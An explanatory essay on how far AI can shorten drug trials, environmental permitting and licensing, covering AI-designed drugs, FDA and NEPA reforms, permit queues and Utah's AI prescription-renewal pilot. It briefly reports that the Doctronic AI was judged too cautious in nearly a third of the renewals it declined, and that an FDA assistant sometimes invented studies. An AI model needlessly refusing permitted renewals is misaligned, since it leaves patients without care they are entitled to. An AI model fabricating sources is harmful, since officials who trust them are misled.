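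### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, with a decision due in early 2027. Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* reports that the pill met its goals in two Phase III trials, in which more than half of the patients had clear or almost clear skin by week 16. The news site AIgazine reports that it also beat apremilast, an existing pill. It is less clear whether AI deserves the credit, because Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI must be involved for a drug to count as AI-designed.

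Rentosertib has a stronger claim. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs. Its Phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Lung function, measured as the amount of air a patient can forcibly breathe out, improved by 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres on the placebo, according to Buntz (2025), *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*. However, fewer than 20 patients received each treatment, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years.

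Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the Phase III programme began in July 2026. Singh says that getting from target to candidate took 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. But Insilico first gave the drug to volunteers in late 2021, so human testing before Phase III took over four and a half years, about three times as long as the AI-assisted search.

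China has been quicker with a different kind of drug. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that the country's regulator conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate Covid-19, after three and a half years of discovery and trials. A laboratory technique first picked out more than 100 promising molecules from a library of 49 billion. An AI model then narrowed them to nine within days, and six of those proved highly active. AI probably wasn't the main reason the trials were short. Most people recover from mild Covid within days or weeks, so researchers soon know whether a drug has helped.

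### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known case for much faster progress is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist and runs the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100.

His argument starts with discovery. He guesses that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of people make these discoveries, and often the same person makes several, which suggests to him that talent matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, he thinks a large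 number of AI scientists could pursue them at the same time and make them ten times as often. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

He thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to detect such a small benefit. A much better drug would need a smaller study. He notes that the Covid vaccines took nine months and argues that they should have taken about two. He thinks there would be enough time for his forecast to come true if each drug took roughly a year, many drugs were in trials at once and only a few rounds of trial and error were needed.

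Trials of more effective drugs need fewer patients. A common rule of thumb is that each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's benefit measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients normally vary. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a drug four times as effective, with a d of 0.8, needs about 25.

Ruling out rare side effects takes many patients, however well a drug works. If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A trial that gave an excellent drug to only 25 people could therefore miss a serious harm that affects one patient in eight. Ruling out a harm that affects one in a thousand takes about 3,000 patients. Regulators might accept more uncertainty for a cure for a fatal cancer, but probably not for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

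In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for trial reform, responds to Amodei's later suggestion that trials would take about one year. Teslo argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company that is certain its drug works may still have to recruit patients at dozens of sites and wait for the outcome that matters, which in chronic diseases may be disability or death years later.

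Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, rats with their ovaries removed, and 83.7 per cent of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are fairly rare, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, three to five years and $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap older drugs probably discourage investment too, so trial length may not be the whole explanation. Still, the example shows that predicting accurately which drugs will work isn't enough to produce many new ones.

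Teslo also thinks that AI can't become nearly certain about its drugs without much more data from human trials. Those trials would therefore have to come before the better AI that is supposed to make them unnecessary. Amodei hopes that AI will get around this by building more accurate animal and cell models, or even simulations of the body. He says these models would be especially important for drugs against ageing.

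Amodei's forecast seems most plausible for infections and aggressive cancers, where results come quickly, and least plausible for preventing dementia or slowing ageing. Even in the easier cases, the forecast depends on reform. If a drug still took ten years to get through trials, a discovery made on the first day of his five-to-ten-year period would reach patients only at the end of it. So even if a century of discoveries were made in a decade, many of the treatments would not arrive until the following decade.

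### Faster routes through the trials

The Covid vaccines are the best evidence that institutions can move quickly. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. CenterWatch's *IQVIA Institute Analyzes Unprecedented Speed of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* reports that a set of Covid trials saved an average of 26 months in Phases II and III. The FDA took three weeks to grant the first vaccine emergency authorisation, but full approval came the following August.

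The pandemic also made the vaccines faster to test. Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 40,000 people and needed 170 of them to catch Covid before it could report its final result. The virus was spreading so fast that this took less than four months. Few trials for other diseases can produce a result that soon.

Later American reforms focused on the review. In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, promising a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Companies would submit manufacturing details and draft labels early, and a team of reviewers would meet for a single day instead of sending the application round several offices. The first four approvals met the deadline, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*, but one was for a version of an antibiotic first approved in 2002.

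Critics of the FDA's faster drug reviews worried about both safety and politics. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions* that reviewers normally analyse a company's data from scratch, and that he couldn't see how the FDA had the resources to do this so quickly. The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reports that vouchers went to drugmakers that had agreed to cut their prices, and that officials delayed two reviews partly over safety concerns, including a patient's death.

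By November 2026, the FDA had given vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the agency had shelved the program. An FDA spokesperson said it was still running. Even if the program continues, it can shorten the wait for a drug by only about ten months.

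Redesigning the trials could save much more time. In a platform trial, several drugs share the same clinics and placebo group, and new drugs can join without a new trial being set up. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from such a trial in ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. It assumes that a combined Phase II and III would take 37 months, compared with 6.7 years for separate trials. That would save about three and a half years, roughly four times what a voucher would save. The ALS trial followed each patient for only six months before comparing results, so the design would save less time where patients need years of follow-up.

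Regulators could also let the first human trials start sooner. For most early trials in Australia, a company needs approval only from an ethics committee and then notifies the regulator. Teslo estimates from informal interviews with industry leaders that patients there get their first dose about twice as fast as in the United States. Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil* reports that Marty Makary, who then led the FDA, promised similar changes in spring 2026 but left before announcing any details. US health regulators announced new measures to speed up trials that autumn, according to KSL.

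Some very rare diseases have too few patients for ordinary trials. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disorder using a gene-editing therapy that they had developed in about six months for his particular mutation. For such cases, Makary's FDA introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway, which lets it approve bespoke treatments on evidence from a few patients if the treatment corrects a well-understood cause. The pathway suits AI well, because AI could help design a new version of a treatment for each mutation. It offers much less for common conditions such as heart disease, which rarely have a single cause that doctors could correct.

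### Thalidomide and the drugs that came late

The strongest historical argument for caution is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies, often missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the American company seeking approval for more safety data until the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. The FDA counted 17 affected babies in the country, some born to mothers who had taken samples the American company gave to doctors. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

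Kelsey's delay was valuable because the drug's harm became clear in patients elsewhere in the meantime, but not every country can wait for the others. She also relied on safety powers that the FDA had held since 1938. Thalidomide is therefore a good argument for checking safety, but a weaker one for the 1962 requirement, which is a major reason trials are now so long.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 American law requiring proof that new drugs work had cut their number by more than half without making them noticeably better. Critics answered that the number had started falling before 1962 and also fell in Britain, which had no such law. But it fell less in Britain, so the law was probably responsible for some of the American decline.

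Other researchers tried to count the deaths caused by delay. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found in the 1970s that many drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in America. He estimated that one of these, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes, in a few cases blinding them, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Safer drugs of the same type did save many lives, so Wardell was right that the delay did harm, but the injuries from practolol also showed why regulators hesitate.

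Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra strictness compared with other countries prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. His range is wide because nobody knows how many patients would have taken the delayed drugs. Such calculations also rely on hindsight, since they count drugs that are now known to be good.

There is better evidence about the faster reviews that followed the 1992 reform. The economist Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though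 FDA staff disputed their data.

These results support faster reviews more strongly than shorter trials. A faster review can examine the same evidence if the agency has enough capable reviewers, while a shorter trial usually produces less evidence. If AI designs much better medicines, each year of waiting will lead to more deaths than it did in any of these studies. But if those medicines work in entirely new ways, experience with older drugs will help less in guessing what a short trial has missed.

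## Can AI speed up permits and paperwork?

AI ought to shorten the delays in building a power plant more easily than those in a clinical trial, because much of the plant's delay comes from reports, hearings and queues rather than from waiting for patients to respond to treatment. A large solar farm or transmission line in the United States may need an environmental review, consents from several other agencies, local zoning approval and a connection to the grid, and opponents can then challenge it in court. Language models can already draft parts of the reports, but how much time that saves depends on how long a project spends waiting for someone to write a document.

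### From environmental review to the courtroom

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review a project's environmental effects, at one of three levels, before they approve or fund it. A categorical exclusion takes days or weeks and covers actions that normally do little harm. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for effects that are minor or unknown. An environmental impact statement is the full study, required when agencies expect significant effects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that 91 per cent of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions. But many of these exclusions cover research grants and administrative tasks, and large projects are more likely to need the full study.

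For a full environmental impact statement, the agency announces its plans, asks the public what to examine, publishes a draft, invites comments, answers them and publishes a final version. The median statement completed in 2024 took 2.2 years, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews. After publishing the final version, the agency must wait at least 30 days before it decides, but the median gap is 2.8 months. Faster writing could not shorten this gap because the statement is already complete.

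Other agencies issue their own permits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* (2026) uses data from a federal dashboard that tracks major infrastructure projects. Consultations on endangered species took a median of three and a half to six months, and permits to build in wetlands took 10.4 months. Wetlands permits took 27.7 months for projects in FAST-41, a coordination scheme mainly for projects costing over $200 million. Agencies cannot start work on some of these permits early. For instance, the Army Corps of Engineers can approve only the least damaging practicable option for a wetland, so it must first know from the environmental review which options exist.

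The agency in charge can matter as much as the type of permit. A right of way across federal land took a median of 11.9 months to get from the Bureau of Land Management and 43.8 months from the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

State, local and tribal decisions on the same dashboard took a median of 11 months. Zoning is the most openly political of these decisions, since a county board can refuse a project just because residents don't want it. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted in September 2026 to pause new data centre applications, according to a headline shown alongside Data Center Dynamics' *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

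The developer must also apply to connect to the grid. Engineers simulate how the plant would affect the network and work out which upgrades the network would need. If one project withdraws, they may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it in the queue. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a company that sells data on these queues, finds that the median plant that began operating in the first half of 2026 had applied 4.8 years earlier. At the end of June, 1,919 gigawatts of proposed plants were waiting, more than the capacity of all the country's existing power plants.

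Opponents file roughly 100 to 150 NEPA lawsuits a year, according to *NEPA*, the law firm Carlton Fields' review of recent changes. Agencies win about 80 per cent of cases over full impact statements. Even when they win, the median time from approval to the final ruling is nearly two years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*.

| Stage | Recent median | What takes the time |
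|---|---|---|
| Full environmental review | 2.2 years | Field studies, writing, public comments, pauses |
| Wetlands permit | 10 months, or 28 for FAST-41 projects | Waiting for a settled design, then the agency's own work |
| State, local or tribal approval | 11 months | Hearings, negotiation, political choice |
| Grid connection | 4.8 years from application to operation | Queues, engineering studies, construction |
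| Court challenge, if any | Nearly 2 years | Legal argument and the court's calendar |

Many of these stages overlap, so their lengths can't simply be added. Suppose a developer applies for everything on the same day, and its investors refuse to build until the lawsuit ends. The review, the gap before the decision and the lawsuit would take about four and a half years, slightly less than the typical time to get a plant connected and running. Halving the review would help that developer only if the grid connection also came sooner. This comparison is rough, because the connection time includes construction and any wait for the plant's other permits.

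Even in the environmental review, writing probably takes up a small part of the time. Recent energy statements have a median length of 212 pages, and Zapatka and Landau count 500 words as a page. Five specialists who each finished one page a day would need about nine weeks to write that much. Appendices, redrafting and field surveys add a lot of work, but writing still seems unlikely to fill most of the 26 months. The Council's figures also include periods when nobody was working on the review, because the applicant changed its plans, the money ran out or the agency turned to other work.

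### What the reforms have changed

In June 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to complete a full environmental impact statement, though they can extend the deadline. It also limited the main text to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of energy statements afterwards fell from 260 pages to 212, although 35 per cent of new statements still exceeded the 300-page limit.

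Nobody has yet shown that the law made reviews faster. C3 News Magazine reports that 39 per cent of statements completed since the law met the two-year limit, up from 29 per cent before. But the share had already reached 41 per cent in 2022, and the median time had been falling since 2019. Many of the statements completed in 2023 and 2024 were started before Congress passed the law.

Reusing earlier studies may save more time than limiting the length of new ones. An agency can study a whole region or type of project once, then prepare a shorter "tiered" statement for each site. For low-carbon energy, Zapatka and Landau found that tiered statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The sample was small, and the comparison leaves out the time agencies spent on the broader study.

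Later reforms reduced what agencies have to do. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about how much a review must cover. The Council repealed its binding rules for environmental reviews that year and made the repeal final in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) lists a 2025 law under which an applicant who pays 125 per cent of the cost of a full review should receive the review within a year. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would stop judges from cancelling approvals or halting projects over NEPA violations.

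The Interior Department went further and announced that it would complete full statements within a month. E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* reports that the department finished one of the shorter assessments in 14 days. But Gerard (2026) found in *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* that wind and solar projects had not received faster reviews. The length of a review therefore depends partly on which projects the government favors.

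Grid queues have improved more visibly. The median project spent five years in the queue in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a trade association. But Interconnection.fyi, whose figures differ slightly, found that the wait fell from 5.5 years in 2025 to 4.8 in the first half of 2026. It credits a federal reform called Order 2023, which replaced first-come, first-served studies with studies of whole groups of projects and made speculative applications more expensive. Developers who gave up in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 for those who gave up in 2025.

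The backlog also shrank because developers left. In the first half of 2026, projects totalling 245 gigawatts withdrew, while new applications added 224 gigawatts. PJM, the largest US grid operator, removed 353 old projects at once because their developers had not reapplied under its new rules. Half a year is too short to show that the shorter wait will last. Still, the change shows that better rules about who may join can shorten a queue without any advance in AI.

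### The Texas pause

Texas is an unusually clear example of a delay that officials chose. Developers had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts of new demand (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That was more than five times the grid's record demand in 2023, so many of the requests were probably speculative.

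On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, who had previously welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid. Projects had to stop until they were audited (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). ERCOT, the grid operator, delayed "Batch Zero", its review of the first group of large requests. On 21 September Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

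Some construction permits went through anyway. After campaigners noticed, Texas's environmental regulator suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The system could handle applications quickly, and officials switched it off to enforce a decision to go slowly.

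Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centres on hold until legislators passed stricter laws. The environmental regulator resumed issuing permits later that month. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX received one for a $24 billion project. At the start of December, ERCOT expected to finish the audit on the 10th and discuss it with regulators on the 17th. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that Hinojosa had pledged to impose a moratorium when she took office the following January.

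AI could have done some of the work on the audit, which had more than 250 questions and covered over 400 projects. Software could summarise that many replies in a day. But the companies still had to find the answers, and the governor had decided that nobody could connect until regulators had them. Voters then chose a candidate who wanted a longer pause. Before they agree to a project, residents can reasonably ask who will pay for new power lines and whether there is enough water. A general AI might answer those questions sooner, but residents could still dislike the answers.

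### What AI does inside agencies

PermitAI, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), is the most developed American project for environmental reviews. Its archive holds more than 120,000 documents from about 60,000 past reviews. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) describes a chatbot that searches the archive and a tool that sorts public comments by the concerns they raise. Another tool helps specialists draft and review documents. PNNL is also developing tools that check citations and help staff decide whether a project qualifies for a categorical exclusion.

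The Department of Energy reports that more than 700 people have tested the search tool, with efficiency gains of around 50 per cent in research. It says the comment tool reduces the time needed by 94 per cent on average and processes more than 2,500 comments an hour. These figures come from the project's own testing. They cover the work officials do before answering the comments, and don't measure how much sooner an applicant gets a decision.

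PNNL and the AI company OpenAI have also tested how well AI can draft impact statements. According to ExecutiveGov, 19 specialists designed the tasks, which included 102 test cases from the published statements of 19 agencies. PNNL (2026) called the drafts promising but said the systems still needed human oversight. The test used published statements, so people had already surveyed the sites, chosen between the alternatives and settled the arguments. In a real project, that work would come before much of the drafting.

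The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Shortly before the launch, the agency quoted an official who said AI had cut some scientific review tasks from three days to minutes. In July, CNN reported that employees said Elsa sometimes invented studies. Even if the official's figure is typical, saving a few days on some tasks doesn't shorten a drug's review by months, and staff must spend some of the saved time checking that the studies exist.

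ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. This was a plan, not a measured saving. Even if Gemini saved a month of drafting, it would not shorten the public comment period, which normally lasts 30 to 60 days, or the White House review, which can take up to 90 days for an important rule.

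The best evidence that software can shorten the whole wait comes from much simpler permits. Chaudhri and colleagues describe a company, Symbium, that has translated parts of California's permitting rules into code so software can process applications for rooftop solar panels. SolarAPP+, a similar tool developed with federal support, checks designs automatically and can issue a permit immediately. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that projects using it finished roughly two to three weeks sooner than other projects.

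These tools work because the rules are precise. A computer can check whether a cable is thick enough or a panel is too close to the edge of a roof. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a transmission line spoils a valley. The rooftop tools also issue the approval, whereas a tool that only drafts documents faster leaves applicants waiting for an official to read them.

### Why a faster office can still have a queue

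A simple model shows when faster work shortens a wait. Suppose that cases arrive at random, that some take longer than others, and that an office deals with them in order. Under the standard assumptions, the average time from arrival to decision is

1/(capacity − arrivals)

If an office has the capacity to handle ten cases a week and receives nine, a case takes one week on average. If arrivals rise by a tenth, to 9.9 a week, the average becomes ten weeks, because the office has almost no slack to catch up after a busy week.

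If AI doubles both numbers, the office can handle 20 cases and receives 18, and the average wait falls to half a week. So more applications cancel out the benefit of AI only if they use up the extra capacity. With 19.9 applications, the average wait would be ten weeks again, even though the staff were working twice as fast.

AI could also make parts of each case slower. Suppose the office's staff spend four hours on a case, two drafting the decision and two reading objections and checking the draft. AI cuts the drafting to 24 minutes, but longer objections and unreliable drafts double the reading and checking to four hours. Each case now takes 4.4 hours, so the office finishes about 9.1 cases a week instead of ten.

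| Situation | Capacity per week | Arrivals per week | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original office | 10 | 9 | 1 week |
| Slightly more applications | 10 | 9.9 | 10 weeks |
| Capacity and applications both double | 20 | 18 | Half a week |
| Faster drafting, slower checking | 9.09 | 9 | 11 weeks |

In the last row, AI has cut drafting time by 80 per cent, and the average wait has risen from one week to 11 weeks. The numbers are invented, and a busy office would probably respond by hiring people or checking less carefully. But they show why a large time saving on one task is poor evidence about the length of the queue. The formula also leaves out fixed periods. If the law gives neighbours 45 days to comment, or a bird survey must wait for the nesting season, even an office with no backlog cannot finish sooner.

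Officials may also use spare capacity to be more careful. Chaudhri and colleagues argue that agencies suffer more for allowing something that later causes harm than for delaying something useful. Some of the earliest environmental impact statements, for example, were under ten pages long, but by the late 2010s the median final statement was 447 pages. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the risk of lawsuits is a major reason. If AI lets agencies write pages with little effort, they may add many more to protect themselves in court, and the page limits don't apply to appendices.

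### Objectors use AI too

Applicants can use AI to correct mistakes before they apply, which would save everyone time, but they can also use it to submit many more applications. Opponents can use AI too. In Britain, a service called Objector charges £45 to examine a planning application, find grounds for opposing it and write an objection letter. Neighbours who would once have complained about their view can now cite the local plan and relevant policies. Some of those objections will be correct and might improve the project, but a planning officer still has to read them all.

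Mass campaigns have also become easier to run. The Los Angeles Times reported that in 2025 a campaign used a platform with AI tools to send southern California's air quality regulator more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed limits on gas heaters. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written. The regulator's board rejected the limits, but the proposal had other opponents too, and the emails may not have decided the vote.

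A large number of comments won't necessarily overwhelm an agency. At the speed the Department of Energy claims, PermitAI's comment tool could sort those 20,000 emails in eight hours. Repetitive emails are easier to answer, because the agency can group them and respond to each point once. A thousand different letters that each raise a plausible legal argument would be much harder, because a US agency that ignores a significant comment gives its opponents a reason to sue.

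Careless use of AI has already made work for judges and opposing lawyers, who have had to find the errors. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, collects cases in which litigants relied on material that AI made up, such as non-existent precedents. He had recorded more than a thousand by the spring of 2026. But people who can't afford a lawyer may also bring better cases with AI's help, so some extra lawsuits will expose real mistakes by agencies. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* notes that a searchable archive of old reviews could help campaigners and the public as well as officials. A group that finds a forgotten study of the river in question, for example, can make a stronger objection much faster than before.

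How much AI speeds up approval will probably depend on the kind of case. Faster processing should shorten the wait for a simple permit with clear rules, since there is little to dispute. A large project gives opponents far more grounds for objection, and each of them can use AI to research their case.

### Human checking as the scarce step

A 2026 paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, applies this worry to the whole economy. Christian Catalini, one of its authors, explains the argument in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*. AI makes work cheap to produce, but somebody still has to check the work and take responsibility for it. Learning to check well takes years of experience, so the supply of good checkers grows slowly. He calls verification "the last mile and the final bottleneck" for many tasks. If companies use the work without checking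 it, the result is what he calls a hollow economy, full of output that nobody can trust.

Catalini also thinks that automation could reduce the supply of people who can check AI's work. Companies that give routine work to AI hire fewer juniors, so fewer people become experts by doing that work. When senior experts correct a machine, their corrections help train it to replace them. A permit office could have the same problem if new staff no longer drafted the easy sections of impact statements.

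PermitAI can process 2,500 comments in an hour, but an official who spent one minute checking each would need about 42 hours. The official could instead check a random sample of 100 in less than two hours. Even if all 100 were in the right category, though, the true error rate could still be around 3 per cent. That would leave about 75 comments in the wrong category, and a lawyer could later cite one of them in court.

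Checking work can take less time than doing it. Opening a cited study is quicker than finding one, which is why PNNL's tools link their claims to sources. Catalini wants more tools that help people check, by summarising what an AI has done and flagging anything unusual, as instruments do for a pilot. Officials could also check the parts of a review that affect the decision and skim the rest. Whether they will risk this depends on the courts, and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling should make it safer.

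The argument is strongest for today's systems, which make mistakes that specialists would not. A general AI could by definition check an environmental review about as well as specialists can, and thousands of copies could work at once. Catalini himself expects machines to match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade. If they do, the shortage of expert checkers would mostly disappear, except where the law still requires a person to read the evidence and give reasons for the decision. In those cases, the office could issue only as many decisions as that person could properly review and sign.

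## What permission does an AI need before it can advise or act?

An AI that can check an environmental review as well as any specialist still could not sign it. The signature is one of several legal obstacles that people tend to group together as "regulation". A government may have to approve the product, or a law may reserve the task for licensed professionals. Even when the law allows an AI to do the work, it may require a person to supervise. A hospital may also avoid a legal tool for fear of having to pay damages.

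| Gate | Example | Who controls it | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product approval | Software that reads scans | The FDA | Evidence that the software works |
| Professional licence | Prescribing medicines | State legislatures and licensing boards | A new law or a waiver |
| Human oversight | Credit or hiring decisions in Europe | The EU, through its AI Act | A competent person with the power to overrule the AI |
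| Liability | Compensation for an injured patient | Courts and insurers | Insurance at an affordable price |

Getting one kind of permission does not give an AI the others. The FDA can clear a program to detect an eye disease, for example, but that clearance does not allow the program to prescribe the treatment.

### Clearing medical software

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of software, including general wellness apps and some tools that advise doctors. An advisory tool qualifies only if it lets the doctor independently check the reasons for its advice and does not analyse medical images. The exemption for advisory tools does not cover advice to patients.

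Health chatbots mostly stay outside medical device regulation by offering general information. OpenAI, for instance, says the health service it launched in January 2026 is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that explains how insulin works is probably not a medical device, while one sold to tell diabetics how much to inject probably is. The same model could do both, so whether it counts as a device can depend more on what its maker claims than on what it can do.

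If the software is a device, the evidence the FDA requires depends on the risk and on whether a similar product is already on the market. Most makers use a route called 510(k), in which they show that their product is about as safe and effective as an older one. This often means running the software on stored scans and comparing its answers with those of specialists. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. A device with low or moderate risk and no older product to compare it with can take the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

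LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, went through the De Novo route in 2018. Its maker tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics, where it correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with the disease and 90 per cent of those without. Later products could use it as their comparison. The first medical chatbot to be approved might also make approval easier for later ones, but it would be much harder to test because patients can ask it about anything.

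The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none used generative AI or a large language model. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 per cent of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version had gone through 510(k), the route for devices similar to ones already on the market. FDA review is therefore fairly quick for narrow tools that resemble older ones, and most of these tools read scans. But as of September, the FDA had not authorised any system resembling a general AI.

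Updates pose another problem, because a company may want to retrain its model every few months. A change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new submission, so the FDA lets companies get a plan approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and what could go wrong. The company can then make those changes without a new submission. IntuitionLabs reports that about 10 per cent of new AI clearances included such a plan by 2025. These plans suit a scan reader that will learn from more scans, but are less suitable for a chatbot that runs on another company's general model, because the chatbot's maker may not know what the model's next version will do.

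### Utah's AI prescriptions

Prescribing requires a licence, and no AI can hold one. Utah has not changed that rule, but its AI office can agree not to enforce particular state laws against a company during a trial. In January 2026 the office announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state does not enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company meets the contract's safety terms.

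To renew a prescription, a patient confirms that she is in Utah, chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The list of medicines leaves out injectables and drugs for pain or ADHD. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the AI then checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each class of medicine before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI is meant to work alone, apart from spot checks.

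In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewing prescriptions in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic prefers to quote 97 per cent, a more lenient measure that counts the AI as right if either the first or the second reviewer agreed. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. Doctors also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew.

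Later figures were less impressive. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data obtained by Utah journalists, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up more than 2 per cent of that group. Ten volunteer clinicians have begun checking the results for the state.

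Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of the nine drug classes before it could leave the first phase. At the pace of the first nine months, those 2,250 refills would take almost three years, even if patients spread their requests evenly across the classes. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* suggests that each class can move on separately, in which case refills of common medicines could become fully automatic much sooner.

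The state's medical licensing board learnt of the trial only after the agreement was in place. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The board's chair, Alan Smith, a family doctor speaking for himself, said he often finds that patients' health has changed when he sees them after six months. Researchers wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that no public information shows the AI can see patients' blood tests or doctors' notes, although some of the medicines can't be used safely without blood tests.

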